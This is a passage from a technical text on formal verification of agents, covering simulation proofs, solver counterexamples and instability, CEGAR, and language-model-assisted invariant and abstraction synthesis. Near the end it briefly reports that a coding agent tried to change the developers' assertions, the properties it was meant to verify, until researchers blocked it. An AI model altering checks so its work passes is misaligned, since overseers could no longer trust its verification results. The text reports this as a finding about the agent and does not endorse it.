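The solver refutes it. To find the problem, we can submit the four parts of the conclusion separately. The first two are provable. The third requires the robot to have some charge left after the step, and it fails only at $x = 0$ and $b = 1$, when the robot leaves the dock with its last unit of charge. The fourth, the invariant for the new state, fails whenever $b = x + 1$.

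We have to look at the runs to find out whether the robot can ever be at the dock with $b = 1$. The obligation does not include the size of the battery, so the solver returns the same values for every battery.

With a full charge of 10, the state $x = 0$, $b = 1$ is unreachable because its sum $x + b$ is odd. The sum is still always even, since the new guard does not change how the actions affect it. We can therefore add "$x + b$ is even" as a second invariant. It excludes every state with $b = x + 1$, where the sum is $2x + 1$. In the remaining states the weaker guard implies $b \geq x + 2$, so the old proof works again and shows that the programmer's change was harmless.

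Now suppose that a full charge is 9. Each trip out and back by one step costs 2 units, so the robot can make four such trips, and the next step strands it:

$$(0, 9) \to (0, 7) \to (0, 5) \to (0, 3) \to (0, 1) \to (1, 0)$$

Each pair is $(x, b)$, and each of the first four arrows stands for a step out and a step back. The counterexample was spurious for one battery but shows a real fault with the other.

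Writing down the evenness invariant is also useful. If someone later replaces the 10 with a 9, the obligation for the initial state fails immediately, because $0 + 9$ is odd. Without the invariant, the safety of the weaker guard would depend on an unstated fact about the battery.

### Replaying a counterexample

We found the stranding run by searching forwards from the initial state, but we can also search backwards from $(0, 1)$. Only a "back" step leads to the dock with less than a full charge, so the robot was previously at $(1, 2)$, and before that at $(0, 3)$ or $(2, 3)$. The charge rises by one unit with each step back, so the search ends when the battery is full. For a full charge of 10 this takes nine steps, and every possible distance is then odd, so the robot cannot be at the dock. For a full charge of 9 it takes eight steps, and the robot can be at the dock.

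The search ended only because the battery has a maximum. A balance or a log without an upper limit may have infinitely many earlier states, so the search may never end. If the search finds a run that reaches the counterexample's values, the counterexample is real. Stopping after a thousand steps without finding one doesn't settle whether it is real. The usual way to show that it is spurious is then to find an invariant that excludes those values.

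A reachable counterexample does not always mean that the agent is faulty. Suppose we restore the original guard and the full charge of 10, but propose the invariant $b \geq x + 1$. The solver refutes the obligation for "out" with $x = 4$ and $b = 6$, which leads to $x = 5$ and $b = 5$. The robot does reach the first of these states after four steps and then moves to the second, but it still gets home, with no charge left. The invariant is too strong and needs changing.

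Checking that the property holds in the last state of the counterexample is not enough, though. With the weaker guard and a full charge of 9, the robot can go from $x = 4$, $b = 5$ to $x = 5$, $b = 4$. The property holds there because the robot still has charge, but the robot cannot get home and is stranded four steps later. One has to follow the run further or prove that no later state violates the property.

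Obligations can also become too strong when a tool generates them. Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini (2008), in *Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees*, describe a generator that sometimes has to remove variables from formulas. Together, $v = w$ and $w \geq 3$ imply $v \geq 3$, which should remain when $w$ is removed. If the tool removes $w$ from each formula separately, nothing about $v$ is left. An obligation that needs $v \geq 3$ then fails, even though the agent is correct. Mermet and colleagues note that exact removal is very hard in general and that the efficient methods are approximate.

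### Runs that only the abstract model allows

The counterexamples so far came from failed obligations. A different kind appears when all obligations are proved but the abstract model violates the property. A model checker then returns a run of the abstract model, and the agent might not have a corresponding run.

Bensalem, Graf and Lakhnech, in *Abstraction as the Key for Invariant Verification*, give an example with readers and writers that share a resource. A writer may start only when nobody else is active. The abstract model records only whether the number of writers is zero or positive. Because a positive number minus one may still be positive, the abstract model allows one writer to start and then two writers to finish, which cannot happen in the real system.

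Their test for such runs works backwards from the end:

1. Take all concrete states that the last abstract state stands for.
2. Find the concrete states from which the last action leads into this set, and keep those that belong to the previous abstract state.
3. Repeat this for each earlier action.
4. If the set becomes empty, the run is spurious. If an initial state is left at the end, there is a real run.

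Suppose the run ends with no writers. Then there was one writer before the second "finish" and two before the first. But a "start" always leads to exactly one writer, so no concrete state is possible at this point and the run is spurious. Splitting the abstract state "some writers" into "one writer" and "more than one" removes the run from the abstract model.

### When the answer is "unknown"

When a solver returns "unknown", it gives no values to replay, but the time it took is informative. In *Cazamariposas*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues studied 615 solver queries that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. In some failures the solver stopped almost at once, with plenty of time left, and in the rest it ran until the time limit. Among the queries from the verification tool Verus, about 43% failed within a second, and hardly any failed between one second and the ten-second limit.

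Quick "unknown" answers and timeouts have opposite causes. In the older and larger of the two query collections, the solver had created a median of 4,587 instances of quantified facts before a quick "unknown" and 270,396 before a timeout. After a quick "unknown", the solver is probably missing an instance that the proof needs. An extra assertion that mentions the right term can supply it, but more time will not help. After a timeout, the solver has probably been generating irrelevant instances, so it is better to hide definitions.

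It can be hard to guess which definition to hide. In one example, a lemma depended on a file with six function definitions and 27 imported libraries, and the trouble came from a function in one of these libraries that was unrelated to the lemma. A tool found it by comparing a successful version of the query with a failed one and looking for facts with far more instances in the failed attempt. The tool repaired 70% of 615 queries, most of them by changing the treatment of a single quantified fact.

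Many solvers that return "unknown" can still print the values they had reached. These values are only a candidate counterexample, because they may violate a quantified assumption that the solver did not fully check. If the assumption is about a log with three entries, a short program can check it. If the values satisfy every assumption and make the conclusion false, they refute the obligation. Otherwise, the violated assumption shows which of its instances the solver was missing.

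Model-based instantiation, which tests candidate values against a whole quantified formula, lets a solver return "sat" more often. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Sundance* that program verifiers typically turn it off. Someone who suspects an obligation is false should turn it back on for that obligation, even if it makes other proofs slower.

With a first-order prover, one can run a model finder on the same formulas at the same time. The prover searches for a contradiction, while the model finder searches for an example that satisfies the assumptions and the negated obligation. At most one can succeed. Sometimes neither does, because most model finders search only for finite examples. Suppose the assumptions require that every agent may delegate to some agent, that delegation is transitive, and that no agent may delegate to itself. Only infinite examples satisfy these assumptions,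 such as the natural numbers with delegation to any larger number. If the obligation does not follow from them, every counterexample is therefore infinite, and both programs may run forever.

A theory is undecidable if no program can give the right answer for every formula in it. A particular formula may still have a short proof, so an undecidable theory is no reason to give up on an obligation. One option is to replace the difficult term with a variable. If braking distance brings in $v^2$, we can write $s$ in its place and assume only $s \geq 0$. A proof that works for every such $s$ also works for $s = v^2$. If the solver finds a counterexample instead, we check whether its values satisfy $s = v^2$. If they do, as with $v = 3$ and $s = 9$, it is also a counterexample to the original obligation. If they don't, as with $v = 3$ and $s = 4$, we have to give the solver another fact about squares.

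Trying another solver also makes sense. Shah and colleagues ran several on 11,674 queries from Dafny projects. Developers had already verified these projects with the solver Z3, so all the queries should be provable. Within a minute, Z3 proved 98.0% of them, Shah and colleagues' own solver Sundance 73.7%, Alt-Ergo 70.4% and cvc5 69.8%. When Z3 also had to write out its proofs, its share dropped to 66.5%. These figures show how often current solvers fail to prove true statements, but they do not rank the solvers in general, because Dafny's formulas are tuned to Z3.

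### How stable the verdicts are

A solver can prove an obligation and then fail to prove it after someone renames a variable. In *Mariposa* (2023), Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues measured how common this is. They took 17,043 queries from six verified software projects and made 180 variants of each by changing the order of the assertions, the names or the solver's random seed, none of which affects whether the query is provable. They called a query unstable if the solver proved some variants within a minute but not others, excluding queries where success or failure was rare.

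With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable overall, and 5.0% were in the worst project. A simulation proof is complete only when every obligation is proved. If each obligation independently had a 2.6% chance of being unstable, a proof with 100 obligations would have about a 93% chance of containing at least one unstable obligation.

When Zhou and colleagues raised the time limit to 150 seconds, fewer queries were consistently unsolvable, but the share of unstable ones stayed about the same. They found more unstable queries by changing the order of assertions than by changing only the random seed, a stability test that some tools offer but that missed many of them.

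Solver upgrades also caused instability. Between two versions of Z3, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. Two small code changes, both concerning the order in which Z3 arranges the parts of an "or", accounted for 192 of them. Z3's developers have since merged a fix. This fits the view of Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, that much of the instability comes from fixable engineering problems rather than a theoretical limit.

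The choice of logic also seems to affect stability. Two of the six projects are versions of the same security software. In the version that keeps to a decidable logic, 0.52% of queries were unstable, compared with 4.27% in the other version, excluding features that the first lacks. Other differences between the projects may explain part of this gap.

Harder queries are less stable. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested 60,000 variants of queries, many from model checkers and similar tools, changing only the order of the assertions, with a time limit of about twenty minutes. For Z3, 8% of randomly chosen model-checking queries were unstable, compared with 29% of queries on which Z3 or cvc5 had timed out. They also count a query as unstable if its running times vary widely, so their figures are not directly comparable with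 the earlier ones. In some cases, one order took almost sixteen minutes and another almost no time.

Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024), in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, attribute 78% of the instability in existing query collections to facts that the proof does not need. Automatically removing such facts reduced instability by 29% for Z3 and 41% for cvc5. Another group rewrote every query into a standard form, which lowered instability by 20% in one project, raised it by 76% in another, and raised it slightly overall. Shah, Zhou and colleagues, in *Instability Track for SMT-COMP*, propose making stability a category in the annual solver competition to give developers a reason to improve it.

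Instability does not make a proof less valid, because all variants of an obligation are equivalent and a proof of one is enough. It is therefore reasonable to run ten shuffled copies in parallel and take the first proof. Readers are less likely to doubt a valid proof than to read too much into a failure. If an obligation changes from "proved" to "unknown" after an edit somewhere else, the edit may not be the cause, so it is worth running the old version of the obligation again under a few different seeds before looking for a fault.

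### Building a model and checking a model

What an "unknown" means for the agent depends on how people use the prover. So far, someone wrote the abstract model and the prover checked it, but the prover can also help build the model. In predicate abstraction, a person chooses yes-or-no facts about the concrete state, such as "$x = 0$", and each possible combination of answers is an abstract state. A program then uses a prover to work out the abstract steps.

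The program starts with an abstract model in which every step is possible, and removes a step only if the prover shows that no concrete step corresponds to it. Bensalem and colleagues prove that such a removal is always safe. Take the robot with its three abstract states, its original guard and a full charge of 10. There are three actions, three states to start from and three to arrive in, so there are $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ queries. For "out" from *Away* to *Stranded*, the query is:

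$$x > 0 \wedge b > 0 \wedge b \geq x + 2 \;\Rightarrow\; \neg(x + 1 > 0 \wedge b - 1 = 0)$$

The prover can prove this, so it removes the step. If it can also use the invariant $b \geq x$, it can remove 22 of the 27 steps, and the five that remain are exactly the steps in the robot's original table. Without the invariant, it can remove only 21, which also leaves the step "back" from *Away* to *Stranded*.

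If the prover returns "unknown" for a query, we keep the corresponding step in the abstract model. The model then allows more than it has to, but it still allows everything the robot can do, so any safety property that holds for the model also holds for the robot. An unnecessary step into *Stranded* would prevent us from verifying the property, but one out of *Stranded* would make no difference because no run gets there. Even if the prover timed out on all 27 queries, the abstract model would be correct, but useless.

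In *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*, Graf and Saidi always treat an abstract state as reachable unless the prover shows otherwise, and their program never asks a person to complete a proof. To save queries, they ask whether each chosen fact must be true or must be false after a step, rather than asking about every pair of states. If the prover can show neither, both remain possible. They also consider only states that the abstract model has already reached. For the alternating bit protocol, they needed 34 queries, which took 68 seconds and produced five abstract states. They also verified a protocol for retransmitting lost messages without help from the user, whereas earlier proofs had depended on invariants that people supplied.

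When the property fails for a model built in this way, either the chosen facts are too coarse or, as Bensalem and colleagues put it, "we did not try hard enough" and the model still contains steps that a better prover would have removed. It is worth repeating the unproved queries with more time before choosing new facts.

The rule is safe only for properties of all runs. Claims that the agent can do something, such as reach the charging station, need a must-abstraction, which includes a step only if the prover has shown that it is possible from every concrete state the abstract state represents. If the prover returns "unknown", the must-abstraction omits the step.

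The program by Afifi and colleagues executes an action only after proving its preconditions. It also stores sets of formulas that the prover failed to prove and does not try them again. If one of these failures was only a timeout, the program would leave out an action that the system can take. That may be acceptable when exploring a design, but a safety check based on such runs could miss a run that violates the property.

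When the prover checks a model that someone has written, an "unknown" has no safe reading. The obligation says that the abstract model can match a certain step. Without a proof, the simulation is not established, and the results about the abstract model do not carry over to the agent. If the abstract model is not fixed, there is a way out, which is to add the missing step to it. Suppose the prover cannot decide whether "back" may lead from *Away* to *Stranded*. We can allow this step in the abstract model, which makes the obligation easier to prove, and then verify the property again. (For the robot this second check would fail, but for a less important step it might succeed.)

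Dunets, Balser and Reif (2009), in *Combining Theorem Proving and Model Checking for Verification of Concurrent Systems*, see an advantage in writing the abstract model by hand and proving it correct interactively. This takes more work, but it gives people more freedom in choosing the model and more ways to make corrections when a proof fails.

### Using failed proofs to find faults

A failed proof is most useful for debugging when it concerns a small part of the agent. Mermet and colleagues design agents in a way that makes this likely. They describe an agent's behaviour as a tree, with the main goal at the top and subgoals and actions below it, joined by operators such as "in sequence", "choose" or "repeat". A generator produces the proof obligations separately for each part of the tree. If one fails, the designer knows which part of the tree to examine, and does not have to verify the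 whole tree again after changing a node.

Each action in the tree has a precondition and a description of what is true if it succeeds and if it fails. For example, a robot on a grid may move right if it is not in the last column. If it succeeds, $x' = x + 1$. If another robot occupies the cell to the right, the action fails and $x' = x$. Suppose a designer claims that this action always moves the robot one cell to the right. The proof obligation must cover both outcomes, so the proof fails, with $x' = x$ in the counterexample. The designer has forgotten the other robots, and can now add a second attempt or a route around them.

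With several agents, faults often occur because one agent interferes with another's work. In this method, the designer can declare a property stable, which means that once it is true, every agent must keep it true. Suppose several robots collect rubbish, and the designer declares that a clean cell stays clean. If one robot has an action that drops its load anywhere, the proof obligation for that action fails. The failed obligation identifies the robot and the action, which may be difficult to work out from a recording of a run in which a clean cell became dirty.

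The designer still has to find out whether a proof failed because of the agent or the prover. For undecidable obligations, Mermet and colleagues suggest generating an automaton from the tree and model checking that instead.

Testing can also help separate the causes. Petiot and colleagues turn the specification of a C program into executable checks, and a test generator looks for inputs that violate them in two stages. The first stage runs the real code, so a violation means the code and the specification disagree. If there is none, the second stage replaces the code of loops and called functions with their descriptions. A violation that appears only in this stage means one of these descriptions is too weak. If neither stage finds a violation, the prover's limits are the likely cause, although the test generator may also have run out of time before trying every path.

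The same comparison works for simulation proofs. With the weaker guard, the robot is never stranded in tests that start from its initial state with a full charge of 10, but it is stranded in some tests that start from arbitrary states with $b \geq x$. This difference points to a missing invariant.

### Reporting what remains open

Projects often finish with a few obligations unproved. Reporting only the percentage proved can mislead, because a single open obligation can be enough to invalidate the simulation argument if it comes from an invariant that links the abstract and concrete models. In the landing gear model from the previous section, the percentage was high, but the open obligations came from these invariants.

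A useful report therefore describes each open obligation individually. For the purchasing agent, an entry might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Obligation | "Buy" preserves the invariant that the balance plus all purchases equals 100 plus all top-ups |
| Verdict | Unknown; no counterexample among logs with up to five entries |
| Attempts | Two solvers (with versions and settings), 60 seconds each, ten shuffled copies; all stopped within a second |
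| Probable cause | No lemma about the sum of a log after adding an entry |
| Properties that depend on it | "The log accounts for all money spent", but not "the agent is never overdrawn" |
| Protection until then | The program compares the balance with the log after each purchase |

The entry should record the prover versions and settings, because another version may return a different verdict. For a refuted obligation, it should also include the counterexample's values and whether anyone has found a run that reaches them. If a program built the abstract model by predicate abstraction, the report should list the steps that were included only because the prover returned "unknown".

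A weaker claim can often still be proved. Bensalem and colleagues show that if the conditions for a simulation hold for all steps that start in a certain set of states, then every run has a match in the abstract model for as long as it stays in that set, including the step that leaves it. For the robot with the weaker guard and a battery of unknown size, the open cases of "out" are those with $b = x + 1$. We can therefore report that the robot never runs out of charge away from the dock, provided it never goes out when $b = x + 1$. The programmer can ensure this with one extra check in the code, which amounts to restoring the original guard.

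## Finding missing invariants and repairing the models

Someone who knows why a proof failed can change the invariants, the relation, the abstract model or the agent itself. Some of these changes invalidate far more existing proofs than others.

| Change | What needs a new proof | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Add an invariant | The invariant, for the initial states and every action | Nothing, because a false invariant fails its own obligations |
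| Change the relation | Every simulation obligation and the linking requirement | The link to the property, if the new relation pairs too many states |
| Add a step to the abstract model | The property on the abstract model | The property |
| Split an abstract state in two | Every obligation that involves the old state | Speed, because the model checker has more states to visit |
| Change the agent | The obligations for the changed actions | Things the agent could do before |

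Adding an invariant is usually the repair that takes the least work. Existing proofs stay valid because each of their obligations only gains an assumption, although extra assumptions can slow a solver down.

Adding a step to the abstract model leaves the old simulation proofs valid, but it can be the wrong repair. Suppose the shop adds a delivery charge of 2 to every order, but the purchasing agent still compares only the price with its balance. With $b = 10$ and $p = 9$, the balance falls to $-1$. The obligation for "buy" fails because the abstract model has no "buy" step from *funded* to *overdrawn*. If we add that step, the prover can prove every obligation again, but the abstract model now violates the property we had verified on it, and the agent can still overdraw. We should instead change the agent's code to compare $p + 2$ with $b$.

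Changes to the agent can also make it too cautious. If the robot went out only when $b \geq x + 11$, it would never leave its dock. All its safety proofs would succeed even though the robot had become useless.

### Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

A program can split abstract states without human help. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, described a loop that does this, now widely known as CEGAR. ("Refinement" here means making the abstract model finer.)

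1. **Build a first abstract model.** Two concrete states share an abstract state if no condition in the program or the property distinguishes them. For example, if $u$ and $v$ range from 0 to 2 and the conditions are $u = v$, $u < v$ and $v = 2$, the nine combinations of values become five abstract states.
2. **Model check it.** If the property holds, it also holds for the concrete model, and the loop ends.
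3. **Replay the counterexample.** Otherwise, the program starts with the initial concrete states that belong to the run's first abstract state. It computes their successors within the second abstract state, then within the third, and so on. If any states remain at the end, the violation is real.
4. **Split a state.** If none remain, the run is spurious. The program goes back to the last abstract state in which it still had concrete states. The ones it had reached there have no step onwards, while other concrete states in the same abstract state do. It separates these two groups and returns to step 2.

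The program includes an abstract step whenever a concrete step corresponds to it, so the simulation holds by construction.

The split matters a great deal in the robot example. Without the invariant $b \geq x$, the robot's abstract model has a "back" step from *Away* to *Stranded*, and the model checker returns the run *Docked*, *Away*, *Stranded*. This run is spurious, because the real robot goes from $(0, 10)$ to $(1, 9)$, and "back" then takes it to $(0, 8)$, which is *Docked*. From a state in *Away*, "back" leads to *Stranded* exactly when $b = 1$ and $x \geq 2$.

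If the program splits off exactly these states, the model checker finds a longer run through states with $b = 2$ and $x \geq 3$. After the next split, it finds one through states with $b = 3$ and $x \geq 4$. The loop ends after ten splits if the charge variable has a maximum of 10, and never ends if it has no maximum. Splitting *Away* by $b \geq x$, the same condition we added by hand as an invariant, removes all these runs at once.

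Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the smallest suitable split is NP-hard, so they use a fast method that may create more abstract states than necessary. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) explains another way to choose a split, called Craig interpolation. A solver first proves that the spurious run is impossible, then extracts from the proof a condition for each point of the run. Every state reachable by following the run to that point satisfies the condition, and no state that satisfies it can complete the run.

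For the robot, $b \geq x$ would be such a condition. But the solver might instead require at least 3 units of charge at the start and at least 2 after one step. These conditions rule out this run but not longer ones, so interpolation is not guaranteed to find the useful condition.

Counterexamples to "eventually" properties are loops, which take more work to replay. If the abstract model of a traffic light merges green and yellow into "go", the abstract light can stay on "go" forever, although the real one always turns red again. The program has to replay such a loop several times to find out whether the concrete model can also repeat it forever. Clarke and colleagues show that it never needs more repetitions than the number of concrete states merged into the smallest abstract state in the loop.

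With finitely many concrete states, CEGAR terminates because no abstract state can be split forever. Clarke and colleagues tried it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers, which two existing model checkers could not handle. After three refinements, their program found an error that nobody had noticed.

### Learning from recorded runs

Recorded runs are an easy source of candidate invariants. *Using Simulated Execution in Verifying Distributed Algorithms*, by Ne Win, Ernst and colleagues, uses such runs for Paxos, an algorithm that lets several computers agree on one value even if some of them fail. The abstract model records little more than which values the computers have proposed and which one they have chosen. The concrete model adds ballots, each of which succeeds if every member of a designated group, called a quorum, votes for it.

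They ran the concrete model with 3 computers and 20 ballots and passed the recorded states to Daikon, a program that starts with every formula of certain simple forms and deletes those that a recorded state contradicts. Of the 27 formulas that remained, 14 were clearly false and, like the claim that a quorum always has two members, held only in the test runs. Another 10 were clearly true, and 3 took some thought to judge.

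The proof needed six invariants, and Daikon had found four of them. The other two were too complex for Daikon's list of formula types, which includes none that contain "there exists", for example. One of the four, that no successful ballot is also marked as dead, is easy to state, but its proof depends on an invariant that Daikon missed. The only harm from false candidates is the time spent reading them, because the prover, LP, checks every invariant that the proof uses.

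Users can also test a relation on runs of the models before trying to prove it. The user writes a table that gives the matching abstract steps for each concrete action, and an interpreter runs both models side by side, checking the relation after every step. For Paxos, this exposed two mistakes in the table. The concrete model can declare a ballot successful twice, but the abstract model can choose a value only once. A ballot can also succeed before it has a value, in which case the abstract choice must wait until the value arrives. After Ne Win and colleagues corrected the table, a program turned it into a proof script for LP, including witnesses and case splits.

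### Guessing and checking with a solver

Recorded runs may miss important cases, but a solver can search for them. Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer (2024), in *Bisimulation Learning*, find an entire relation in this way. Their abstract states are the leaves of a decision tree, which sorts concrete states by linear comparisons with unknown coefficients. The search works like this:

1. An SMT solver chooses coefficients that meet the conditions for a bisimulation on a finite set of sample states.
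2. The solver then looks for a violation among all states, of which there may be infinitely many.
3. If it finds one, that state joins the samples and the search returns to the first step. If no coefficients fit the samples, the tree gets another layer.
4. If there is no violation, the relation is a proven bisimulation.

The bisimulation ignores stuttering, so each leaf also needs a ranking function. Its value decreases with every step until the system moves to a different abstract state, much like the norm in a normed simulation.

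One example is a program that takes two whole numbers and keeps subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. The search starts with the abstract states "finished" and "not finished", then splits "not finished" by whether both numbers are positive. If they are, the program always finishes, and otherwise it never does.

Since the result is a bisimulation, there are no spurious counterexamples to replay. However, the method covers only deterministic systems, in which each state has exactly one successor. This excludes any agent whose model leaves a choice open, such as the purchasing agent with its unknown prices.

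### Asking a language model

Language models can propose invariants that fit no fixed template, but they rarely get a long one entirely right. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant of a two-phase commit protocol, in which computers vote on whether to carry out a transaction. They gave Claude the counterexample after each failure, but it ran out of time after 44 attempts.

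Each attempt had 13 to 26 clauses, many of them correct. But a single clause that is too strong makes the whole invariant fail, and the counterexample does not show which clause is wrong. For example, Claude often claimed that an abort signal goes out only if some computer has not voted yes. In this protocol, a computer can vote yes and then crash, which also leads to an abort.

Their tool, IC3Syn, requests much less at a time. It builds on the algorithm IC3, which keeps a list of conditions $F_0, F_1, F_2, \dots$, where $F_i$ holds in every state that the system can reach within $i$ steps. IC3 looks for a state that satisfies the last condition and is one step away from violating the property, then searches for its predecessors. If the search reaches an initial state, the violation is real. Otherwise IC3 adds a clause that excludes the bad state and, ideally, many similar ones. When two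 neighbouring conditions become equal, that condition is an inductive invariant.

In IC3Syn, the language model proposes these clauses, and model checkers filter them. For two-phase commit, this took two calls to the language model and 171 seconds, and produced an invariant with eight clauses in addition to the safety property.

IC3Syn found invariants for all 29 protocols in the test, including an industrial one that none of four earlier tools had solved. The search covers only small instances with a fixed number of computers, so Cao and colleagues used the proof system TLAPS to prove each invariant again for any number of computers.

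A correct invariant may still be too weak to help. For example, the evenness of $x + b$ was too weak for the robot with its original guard. *Quokka* (2025) therefore tests language models by how much their invariants speed up a verifier.

### Event-B Agent

*Event-B Agent* (May 2026) gives the language model, GPT-5, a larger role. Starting from requirements in ordinary English, it writes the abstract and concrete models as well as the invariants, and repairs them when proofs fail. There are three stages:

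1. **Planning.** GPT-5 distributes the requirements over successive models, from abstract to concrete, and describes in words how the variables of neighbouring models relate.
2. **Writing.** It turns each group of requirements into an Event-B model and the descriptions into gluing invariants. Compiler errors go back to it for correction.
3. **Repair.** A model checker looks for small counterexamples, and then provers attempt the obligations, beginning with those about the gluing invariants. When a proof fails, a set of rules suggests repairs based on the form of the obligation. GPT-5 chooses from a library of small changes, such as strengthening a guard or applying a general assumption to a particular value.

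After each change to a model, the tool replays all proofs, so it cannot count a proof that the change has invalidated.

One repair concerned the program that searches a list for its smallest entry. If the list is empty, the concrete model sets the answer $j$ to 0, while the abstract model leaves $j$ unchanged. The proof obligation that both models agree on $j$ failed until the tool added the invariant that $j = 0$ whenever the list is empty.

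Over 27 systems, the tool proved 97.86% of the obligations in the final models, compared with 89.20% when GPT-5 wrote the models once and automated provers did the rest. It took 74 minutes per system on average. As with the landing gear model, automation was weakest on the obligations that link one model to the next:

| Systems | Linking obligations proved | Without the repair guidance |
|---|---|---|
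| Simple | 100% | 77.78% |
| Medium | 95.56% | 78.78% |
| Complex | 82.13% | 46.53% |
| All | 92.56% | 67.69% |

The guidance clearly helps, but for complex systems almost a fifth of these obligations remained open.

Many of the successful repairs also changed the model being verified. Of the repair functions that helped to prove an obligation, 38% modified the model alone and 19% modified both the model and the proof, for instance by adding an assumption as an axiom. Replaying the proofs cannot detect that an axiom is false of the real system. Changing the model is less of a problem for a new design, because developers can still build the system to match. For an existing agent, it would be safer to let such a tool change only the invariants, the relation and the abstract model.

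### Two checks for an AI-written abstraction

An AI-written abstraction of code can be checked directly against the original. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, October 2026) applies this idea to functions in large C programs. The paper's coding agent, based on GPT-6 Luna, writes a proof harness, a small program that calls one function with arbitrary inputs so that a verifier can examine it in isolation. The harness replaces some of the functions that this function calls with simpler abstractions.

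Each abstraction must pass a soundness check, which is essentially a simulation obligation for a single function. The agent writes a test program that calls the real function with arbitrary arguments and asserts that the abstraction allows the result. If the verifier, CBMC, finds arguments that make the assertion fail, the agent must correct the abstraction.

The second check tests the abstraction's precision. When CBMC reports that the harness can violate an assertion, a tool runs the real program with the same values. If the real program does not fail, the counterexample is spurious, and the agent must tighten the abstraction. The tighter version must then pass the soundness check again.

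In one example, the real function is supposed to return a value between 0 and 10. It first makes negative inputs positive, but this fails for $-32768$, because the largest number of that type is 32767. For this one input, the function returns $-10$. The agent went through four abstractions:

| The abstraction may return | CBMC's counterexample | Real program |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of the type | Input 0, result $-67$ | No failure |
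| $-10$ to 10 | Input 0, result $-4$ | No failure |
| 0 to 10, or $-10$ | Input 0, result $-10$ | No failure |
| 0 to 10, or $-10$ if the input is $-32768$ | Input $-32768$, result $-10$ | Fails |

The procedure is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) with a language model choosing the refinements. An abstraction that allowed only 0 to 10 would have hidden the error, and the soundness check is meant to reject such an abstraction. All four abstractions in this example passed the check, but Shanmuganathan and colleagues report that some language models produced wrong abstractions in their early experiments, and they consider the check mandatory. Another check rejects vacuous results by confirming that at least one run of the harness reaches its end.

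They tested the agent on three known bugs in curl, a program for transferring data, and libuv, a library for input and output. CBMC found all three with the agent's harnesses, and the precision check prevented 11 false reports. On the corrected code, CBMC proved the libuv function safe but was inconclusive for the two curl functions.

The soundness check works only if the real function's source code is available, and CBMC may fail to reach an answer. A counterexample that passes the precision check may still start from a state that never occurs in the complete program. The agent may also never reach a precise enough abstraction. The researchers had to block some of its actions because it tried to change the developers' assertions, which are the properties to verify.

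### Abstract planning domains

Nobody has yet checked AI-written abstractions for planning as strictly. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) gave GPT-4o descriptions of actions with their conditions and effects, and explained in words which details to leave out. They tested four kinds of abstraction on 35 examples, with five runs each. Human experts scored how many of the required changes GPT-4o had made correctly. The last column gives the average scores for the worst and best examples of each kind. These scores come from prompts that included a worked example, except for the first kind.

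| Kind of abstraction | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a detail | Ignore the view from a hotel room | 97–100% |
| Merge alternatives | "Book hotel" and "book Airbnb" become "book accommodation" | 87–100% |
| Merge a sequence | "Enter user name" and "enter password" become "log in" | 48–100% |
| Merge alternative sequences | Preparing and holding a workshop, on campus or online, becomes one action | 44–70% |

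GPT-4o was better at merging actions than at merging the facts that go with them. When several facts should have become one, it often kept too many. It also sometimes merged actions that should have stayed separate. For example, some answers gave a food delivery robot a single abstract action for both collecting and delivering an order.

These scores measure how closely the answers resemble an expert's solution. Banihashemi and colleagues checked the syntax and ran a planner on the results, but they did not formally verify any abstraction. They also did not ask GPT-4o for a refinement mapping, which is needed to define a relation that a prover can check. Such a mapping translates each abstract action into a concrete program and each abstract fact into a concrete formula.

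In *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Cui, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested newer language models in February 2026 and did ask them for a mapping. The abstract models consist of yes-or-no facts and counts, such as the number of balls a robot still has to deliver. A single abstract plan should work for any number of balls.

Their program looks for errors by solving the abstract problem, translating the plan into concrete actions for a few training tasks, and checking whether these actions reach the goal. If something fails, the language model receives a description of the error and tries again, up to ten times. The underlying requirement is a simulation from the abstract to the concrete model, because the agent must be able to carry out every step of the abstract plan.

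With this feedback, GPT-5.2's abstractions solved all the test tasks in three of seven domains, 85% in a fourth and 40% in a fifth. Without feedback, they solved at most 75% in any domain and none in four. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse, and Qwen-3 solved tasks in only one domain.

No model solved any task in the remaining two domains, partly because of the required format. It required each abstract action to correspond to exactly one concrete action, but "walk to the next spanner" may take several. In the other domain, the abstraction needed the distance between two points, which the format cannot express.

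Cui and colleagues do not guarantee that the abstractions are correct. An abstraction that passes on the training tasks may still be wrong for a task with a different layout, and only a proof covering every task in the domain could rule this out.

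## Agents described by actions, beliefs and plans

Designers often describe an agent by what it believes, which actions it can take and which plans it follows. This description defines a transition system whose states consist of the agent's current beliefs and the steps left in its current plan. The abstract and concrete models can then use nearly the same language, which makes a simulation relation between them easier to find.

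### An agent with a plan and an agent without one

Aştefănoaei and de Boer (2008), in *Model-Checking Agent Refinement*, designed two small languages, one for abstract models of agents and one for concrete models. An agent in BUnity, the abstract language, has initial beliefs, basic actions with preconditions and effects, and conditional actions, which restrict when it may use the basic ones. The agent can take any permitted action at any time. BUpL, the concrete language, adds plans and repair rules. A plan puts actions in order, and a repair rule replaces the plan when its next action is impossible.

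In one example, an agent builds a tower from three blocks, A, B and C. At first C is on A, while A and B are on the floor. The finished tower has A at the bottom, B on A and C on B. Until the tower is finished, the BUnity agent may move any free block onto the floor or onto another free block, so it can take the shortest way or move C back and forth pointlessly. The BUpL agent has a plan with two moves, B onto A and then C onto B. The first move is impossible because C is on A. A repair rule then makes the agent put a block on the floor and restart the plan, which works if it picks C.

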